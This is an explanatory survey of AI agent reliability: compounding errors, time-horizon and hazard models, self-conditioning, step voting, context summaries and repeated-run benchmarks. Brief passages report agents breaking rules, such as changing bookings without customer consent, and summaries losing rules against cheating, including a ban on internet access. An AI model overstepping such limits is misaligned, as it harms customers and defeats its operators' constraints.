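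In 2023 Shinn and colleagues kept their agent's lessons in the prompt, partly because reinforcement learning needed so much computing and so many examples. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of building reasoning models and agents. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of its SWE-bench sample with an interface designed for it. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code solved more than 60% of a similar sample without running any tests, and the commercial agents needed only one edit in 54–66% of cases. It is hard to determine how much of that improvement came from training on trajectories and how much from larger models and better data, because the leading companies keep their training methods secret.

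## How errors build up over many steps

A coding agent may need 20 steps to fix a bug and several thousand to build a program. A simple argument concludes that the longer run will almost certainly fail, even with a very good model. It has four premises:

1. The agent gets every step right with the same probability, p.
2. Success at one step doesn't change the odds at any other.
3. One wrong step ruins the whole task.
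4. The agent never repairs a wrong step.

A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n, which shrinks quickly:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Solving it for n shows that an agent has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. That improvement would raise the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point, but the agent could complete runs ten times as long.

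### Repairing mistakes

The fourth premise is the least realistic for an agentic loop, because observations often reveal mistakes in time to fix them. If the agent gets a step wrong with probability e and repairs a share r of its errors, n steps succeed with probability (1 − e(1 − r))^n. For 100 steps and a 5% error rate:

| Errors repaired | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8% |
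| 80% | 37% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% |

An agent that repairs 95% of its errors lowers its effective error rate from 5% to 0.25% per step, which gives it a 78% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. But the experiments on self-critique found that an agent can also spoil correct work while checking it. If it breaks 1% of its correct steps, the success rate drops to 30%.

The repair rate also depends on the kind of error. Syntax errors produce a message at once, so an agent may well fix nearly all of them. If the agent misreads the request, every test it writes may pass, and nothing in its prompt will lead it to correct the mistake.

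### Steps and tasks that differ

Steps also differ in importance. An agent that searches for a misspelled file name loses a few seconds, while one that deletes the wrong folder may be unable to restore it. If only 20 of 100 steps have to be right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 82% of runs, compared with 37% if all 100 have to be right.

Errors tend to cluster, which can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on average, but never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the others. It completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if errors were spread evenly, because its errors often fall in runs that another error would have ruined anyway. Within a single task, however, clustering lowers the success rate. If 99 steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average success rate per step is 99.5%.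 With errors spread evenly at that rate, 61% of runs would succeed, but here only 50% do.

### The half-life model

What counts as a step is often unclear, since one tool call may print a file and the next may rewrite a program. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord avoided this problem by measuring a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. He used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

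Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of this human working time. Call the rate of failure, or hazard, λ. The agent then completes a task of t minutes with probability

S(t) = e^(−λt).

Let h be the length at which it succeeds half the time, which is its 50% time horizon. Then e^(−λh) = 1/2, so λ = ln 2 / h, and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Success halves with every additional h minutes, so h is the agent's half-life. Solving for t gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability q, which is h × log₂(1/q):

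| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 10 seconds |

Under the model, an agent is as likely to complete a 60-minute task as to complete six 10-minute tasks in a row. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

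Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise. The curve fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so the curve would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, though a group that mixes strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern.

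Newer agents also depart from the half-life model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to a later release of METR's data. Of the ten AI models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, nine had an 80% horizon at most 0.25 times as long, while the half-life model predicts 0.32. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The half-life model would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes. But Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, described its performance at 80% as only average and said this puzzled him.

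In that February 2026 article, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model. A further analysis had fitted METR's data with the formula S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task continues when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

This matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. At k = 0.6, the 99% horizon falls from about 1/70 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,200. But METR's curve fits the same data slightly better, and Ord says it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as this formula does. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

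### Whether the risk falls during a task

If an agent's risk of failing at any given moment fell during a task, an agent that had worked well for two hours would be safer to leave unsupervised than one that had just started. Zhao proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't establish that the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 15 minutes on the rest. It would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. It would therefore appear that 55% of runs fail in the first hour and only about a fifth of the remaining runs fail in the second. The hazard seems to fall over time, although it is constant within every task.

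Agents' results vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Differences between tasks make two runs of the same task likely to end the same way, so repeated runs help show how large those differences are. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to account for these differences, the evidence of a falling hazard disappeared. For several leading models, the results suggested a rising hazard. But this analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short task.

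Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. A 48-step chain began with the same steps as a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 24-step runs but only 573 of 800 48-step runs. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 percentage points. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which for Qwen3-8B added only 144 tokens.

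These chains involved no tools, and nobody knows whether METR's longer tasks are harder in the same way. METR's curve can therefore help a manager guess how often an agent will complete a longer task, but not whether the agent has become safer to leave unsupervised halfway through.

### A model's own errors in its prompt

A model can also become more likely to make an error during a run because of what it has already written. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

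Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy per turn declined as the run went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give the same result.

The decline could have come from the length of the prompt or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's record of earlier answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Models with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

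Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another wrong total is more likely after a record full of wrong totals.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do more in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six additions at once. GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432.

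A short program could do this task perfectly, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. To look for the same problem in more realistic work, the researchers read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, often because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

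Telling models to recheck their previous answers gave mixed results. Deleting old turns from the prompt worked better, but it suits this task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

### Consistent and random errors

An agent that fails the same way every time needs a different remedy from one that fails in a new way on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by running models at least 30 times on most questions. They split the error into bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much the answers differ from each other:

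incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the right one with no consistent bias.

Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and, on the software bugs in SWE-bench, with the number of actions. Harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median had similar average scores but were more incoherent, meaning that their failures were less consistent. This doesn't show that length caused the incoherence, since an agent that is already making mistakes may take extra actions as a result.

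The standard remedy for random errors is to combine several attempts. Averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. But Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent's actions often can't be undone, which rules out averaging over repeated attempts at an action such as sending an email.

### Voting before each step

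A harness can avoid that difficulty by collecting votes on the next action before it acts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

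For each move, the harness made several separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model that does not reason at length before answering. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. The harness accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, a required lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

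1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, an agent that takes one vote per step has practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than this, so a lead of three was enough. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes per step stays manageable.

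Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial that ran the model twice on 10,000 positions, it got no position wrong both times. The harness also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because those flaws often accompanied repeated errors. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the method breaks down when a few moves are much harder than the rest. They tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. With 12 pieces a side, the puzzle takes 168 moves, but o4-mini with voting completed it in only 16% of runs. On some moves the model was wrong more than half the time, and voting then favours the wrong answer. If the model has a 40% chance of choosing the right move on each vote, requiring a lead of three votes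 selects that move only 23% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, because a bad move might be easier to spot from its consequences. This raised the success rate to 56%. They also found that the difficult moves varied from model to model, so combining votes from several models might help.

In both puzzles, the researchers supplied the strategy, and the harness could count votes by matching identical moves. A coding agent has to work out at least some of the steps itself, and two correct programs for the same task rarely match word for word, so step-level voting is much harder to apply to ordinary agent work.

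### When the context window fills

The Hanoi prompts stayed short because the current position contained all the necessary information. In most agent tasks, each step depends on more of the history, and a long run eventually produces more text than the context window can hold. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found in *ResearchGym* that a GPT-5 agent working on AI research tasks stopped improving after about nine hours. They list limited context length as one of its problems, along with poor time management and overconfidence in weak ideas.

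Harnesses make room in several ways, each with its own losses:

| Method | What remains in the prompt | What the agent may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | a short account of earlier work | details, reasons and instructions that the summary omits |
| Deleting old tool outputs | the calls and the recent outputs | old outputs, unless it repeats the calls |
| Notes or saved history in files | the location of the files | anything missing from the notes, or in a file it never reopens |
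| Fresh sub-agent | a short brief, in an otherwise empty window | background missing from the brief, and work missing from the sub-agent's report |

A summary of fixed size can't keep every detail of a growing history. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly tosses a coin and will eventually be unable to say how some particular toss landed. Summarising an earlier summary loses still more. The harness could keep the details that later steps will need, but *KVMem* (2026) points out that these are usually not known in advance.

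Summarising an agent's history can also mislead the agent. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), rewording the history can make an open question look settled, and an agent with no note of what is missing has little reason to look for it. Some harnesses therefore leave part of the history unchanged. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. This harness keeps the task request, the latest screen and the last few steps, and organises the older history by goals, constraints, completed and failed work, and open items, with references to the source material.

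Two experiments from late 2026 give very different impressions of how much summarising an agent's history reduces its reliability. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. They interrupted a successful run of each task and had one of 12 models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. Continuing from the summary, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

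These conditions were harsh. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had used, which left none to spare for finding lost information. Some of the runs would probably have failed with the full history too, since three successes don't guarantee a fourth. The more informative result is how the loss varied with the type of work and the point of interruption:

| Share of the run completed | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with no summary |
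|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A web-search agent's evidence existed only in its history, so a later interruption put more of it at risk. A coding agent's progress was also in the files it had edited, so it could often finish the job from those files alone, although a summary helped in the later stages.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. The harness was set to summarise when the prompt reached a threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The choice of threshold made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though the GPT models went through 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest setting. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38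 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. The experiment covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs of each configuration, so it could have missed smaller losses.

None of the four alternatives that Salle and colleagues tried beat an ordinary summary. One saved the complete history to a file, but the agent still had to find what it needed there. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this method lowered the paper score from 0.38 to about 0.24.

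The summaries also lost rules, a more worrying problem that the task scores did not reflect. The program-building tasks came with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its code to see what it has built, but a rule that appeared only in the conversation may be permanently lost. Putting such rules in a file that the harness adds to every prompt, like Anthropic's `CLAUDE.md`, would prevent this loss.

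There is less evidence about fresh sub-agents, though Zhao's arithmetic chains suggest they may help. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a new task and supplied the correct result of step 24, the error rate fell back to that of a short chain. But an agent that hands over its own result passes on any error in it, so a fresh start helps most if something checks the work at the handover.

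## Tests that run the same task many times

Testers can measure an agent's consistency by giving it the same task many times. By changing one condition at a time, such as the wording of the request, they can also find out which changes make it fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues did both on an unusually broad scale. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Parts of their data strongly support this conclusion, but their overall score is a poor way to judge it.

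### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. The version of GAIA they used has 165 questions that people find easy but that take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes and cancels bookings for a simulated customer. The study kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

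Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the software always picked the most probable token. Results still varied, partly because busy servers can round the same calculation differently, which may change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked.

The researchers then varied the conditions:

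| Condition | What changed |
|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users |
| Tools | each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error |
| Data formats | field names, dates and times changed style, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" |

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to flag rule violations in the trajectories, such as changing a booking without the customer's agreement.

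### How the measures work

Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | p | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The researchers average this over all tasks. A score of 0.85, for example, could come from an agent that gets the same result every time on 77% of tasks and four times out of five on the rest. The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1.00 on it. This keeps consistency separate from accuracy, but it means a high score doesn't necessarily indicate that the agent usually succeeds.

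The first version of the study used a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* sets out. It compared the variance of the runs with the largest variance possible at that success rate, but it estimated the two in different ways. With five runs, any task with mixed results came out at 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers explain the correction on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of their results. The old score was still meaningful, since it equalled the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The researchers' essay about the first version gives a range of 30% to 75%, whereas the dashboard's corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. Newer models and other fixes account for some of that difference.

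Robustness is a simple ratio:

robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it

The researchers cap it at 1. If rewording lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 68%, its score for wording is 0.85.

The confidence ratings produce two measures. For calibration, the researchers sort results into ten bands by stated confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and actual success rate, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. For discrimination, they compare every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. Suppose two agents each succeed on seven tasks out of ten:

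| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated on the seven successes | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence stated on the three failures | 70% | 85% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Only agent B's ratings help identify which results to check. The overall reliability score uses the measure in the last row, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). This measure differs little between the two agents.

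### What improved and what did not

On τ-bench, reliability rose moderately from one generation of models to the next. On GAIA it barely rose, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. An airline agent has a short list of tools and a database that responds the same way each time, while a GAIA agent can search the web in many ways.

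Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA and on its harder questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

Twelve of the 15 agents on the dashboard kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tool faults were injected at a rate of 20%. In the researchers' published pseudocode, however, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault would reach the agent on about 2% of calls. The high scores therefore show only that agents can cope with an occasional error message.

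Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, with agents losing between 4% and 24% of their accuracy. Several lost much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. A slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start the agent on a different search, whereas most readings of "cancel my flight" lead to the same few tool calls. Some of the loss may come from faulty rewordings. GPT-4o wrote them, and the filtering that the paper describes removed only stray formatting and very short texts, so rewordings that changed the meaning could have remained.

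Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench from a low base, but for most agents, accepting only the most confident results was no better than accepting results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and it worsened in some of the newest models. Developers have apparently improved models' estimates of how often they fail overall without making them reliable at identifying which results are wrong.

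The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. GPT-4o made all of these judgments, and the researchers acknowledge that model judges have reliability problems of their own.

### How small the improvements are

The dashboard makes it possible to test the headline. Overall reliability scores run from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 17% to 80%. The top reliability score belongs to an agent with 75% accuracy. The least and most accurate agents compare as follows:

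| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Consistency (outcomes, actions and costs) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the 15 agents, it correlates strongly with accuracy (about 0.92). It rises slowly, partly because even the lowest robustness score was 0.84, which left that third of the average little room to improve. The improvement looks much larger when measured as distance from a perfect score. The most accurate agent falls 0.15 short of perfect reliability, compared with 0.31 for the least accurate, and fails about a quarter as often.

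Most of the rise comes from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Its score could rise from 0.17 to 0.80 without the agent getting any better at predicting when it will fail. A weak agent can score well only if it states low confidence, which the early models seldom did.

The discrimination scores support the headline claim better than the outcome consistency scores do. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on discrimination, hardly better than guessing, and no agent scored above 0.75. On outcome consistency, the four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87, and the other 11 between 0.55 and 0.80. The best agents have therefore become somewhat more repeatable, but users still get little warning of which results to distrust.

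Rabanser and colleagues list most of the study's other limits themselves. Two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single task moves accuracy by about four points. The study ran each benchmark in one harness, and the results might differ in a commercial one such as Claude Code. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more repeatable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. The researchers chose which measures to include and how to weight them, although they settled the list before running the experiments. They also had to block several ways that GAIA's answers had leaked to the agents.

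Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and no one knows the full range of tasks an agent will be given.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would need no separate measure of reliability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures fall on tasks that a developer can identify and debug, as the even and uneven agents in the earlier example do.

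Under the consistency formula, an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, if it succeeds 80% of the time on every task, or as high as 1, if it always solves the same four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest. The lowest possible score rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with 99% accuracy would therefore be almost fully consistent, but none of the agents in the study came close to that accuracy.

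Accuracy of 99% may still not be enough for unattended work. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version of the study, puts the level needed for high-stakes tasks at 99.9% to 99.999%. They acknowledge that extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt this projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Nobody has tested that expectation, and their own benchmarks are too small to do so. Running GAIA five times gives 825 task attempts, while demonstrating even 99.9% reliability would require about 3,000 attempts without a failure, as noted earlier.

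### Why a task succeeds once and then fails

Rabanser and colleagues measured inconsistency but did not test its causes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for causes in agents that operate a desktop computer by reading its screen, clicking and typing. They used OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks in ordinary programs. An agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so the result varied between runs on roughly two tasks in five.

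Removing randomness from token selection, an obvious possible cause of inconsistent results, had mixed effects. The researchers tested three smaller models, each with three runs per task. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even without this randomness, each model's share of tasks solved in all three runs was lower than its average success rate.

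Other changes had clearer effects on the larger models. The figures are the share of tasks solved in all three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
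| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, stating the task clearly helped about as much as allowing five retries. Many of the failures therefore came from vague requests that the models read in different reasonable ways, only some of which passed the checker. This fits the sensitivity to rewording that Rabanser and colleagues found.

The researchers used the scoring program to write the clearer instructions, and a simulated user drew on the scoring results to explain failures, so the agents learned something about how the benchmark would judge them. The gains are therefore an optimistic forecast of benchmark scores. This is less of a problem when the results are taken as advice to users, who normally know what they want and can say so.

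Reusing a plan also helped some models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, extracted a plan and gave it to the agent for later runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's share of tasks solved every time rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect the program comparing runs often missed changes Claude made through code instead of on the screen.

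### Rewording and faults in a smaller test

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs, rewording and faults on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% after moderate rewording, which included irrelevant details and mid-sentence corrections. GPT-4o ended at 88.8% and cost 82 times as much to run.

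Gupta also found that agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts but 93.75% of runs with rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many. Some agents abandoned the task after such a refusal instead of waiting and trying again. With 80 runs per type of fault, the difference is four runs, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Chance could also easily explain why a plain loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a loop that had the model reflect on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. *ReliabilityBench* recommends expecting 70–80% success in everyday use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but an experiment with 20 artificial tasks and two runs per setting can't support such a general rule.

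### Repeating a solution the agent can already find

If an agent solves a task on one run and fails on the next, its developer may be able to fix the second run without a better model. Agarwal and Jain tested this in *FIRE*, the September 2026 study of harness rules described above. Besides the small controlled experiment, they ran three GPT-5.6 models twice on each of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, with and without rules:

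| Model | Solved at least once, without → with rules | Solved both times, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 69.0% → 72.4% | 50.6% → 54.0% |
| Terra | 73.6% → 80.5% | 55.2% → 60.9% |
| Sol | 86.2% → 87.4% | 64.4% → 73.6% |

With the rules, Sol, the strongest and most expensive of the three, solved one more task at least once and eight more tasks twice. This is the effect one would expect from rules that prevent careless mistakes at the end of a task, such as letting a server shut down when the session ends. The rules didn't help where the model lacked the necessary skill. For example, one rule made the agent measure whether its program matched the original, but both attempts still failed because it couldn't write a matching program.

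The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Luna did not show this pattern, since both of its figures rose by the same amount. Sol's average success rose by 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 10.9, and its rules raised costs by 48%. The runs with and without rules took place on different dates, so something other than the rules could have caused some of the difference. As noted earlier, Agarwal and Jain sell tools of this kind and drew their rules from the same benchmark.

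### Research tasks that take hours

Repeated runs are rarer for long tasks because each run costs so much. *ResearchGym*, the study mentioned above in which agents stopped improving after about nine hours, is an exception. Garikaparthi and colleagues took the code from five award-winning AI papers and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring programs and the older methods it was meant to beat. A GPT-5 agent then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a better method, with three runs per paper.

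It beat the strongest older method in one run out of 15 and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the successful run, on explaining predictions about time series, it scored 0.589 on one of the two measures, against 0.463 for the published method. It did worse on the other measure, scoring 0.525 against 0.602.

Averaged over the five papers, the best of three runs reached 76% of the published method's score, while the mean run reached 39%. On one task, a model had to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The runs averaged 31% accuracy on it, and the best reached 80%. The older method supplied with the code scored 87%, so even the best run would not have helped a researcher.

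To test whether the agent lacked good ideas, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it the central idea of the missing method. It then reached 79% on the same task, still below the older method. The main difficulty seems to have been carrying out the experiments. In one run, the agent kept checking a stalled job without detecting that the log had stopped changing. These models are now more than a year old, and newer agents would probably do better, but the experiment shows how misleading it can be to report only the best run.

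### Results from late 2026

More recent benchmarks also show large gaps between what agents can do and what they do every time, although the gaps vary widely. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports 15 runs of each of 20 tasks. The last column below shows what five successes in a row would come to if every task were equally hard for the agent:

| Model | Average success | Five out of five | Five out of five, if tasks were equally hard |
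|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 27% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 10% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 9% | 1% |

All five models evidently succeed far more often on some tasks than on others. The table also complicates the claim that reliability lags behind capability. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, average success rose by 18 points, while five-out-of-five success rose by 17 points and almost tripled. Pass^k rises with accuracy, whereas Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures not to. Pass^k is more relevant to someone who wants the same job done correctly every day. With only 20 tasks, though, the 95% intervals for average success overlap even between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

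The best model can depend on whether the user can check the results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) sets programming tasks in unfamiliar code and runs each model five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus on only nine. A developer with a good test suite could run Opus several times and keep the version that works, while one who needs the first attempt to be right would do better with Astra.

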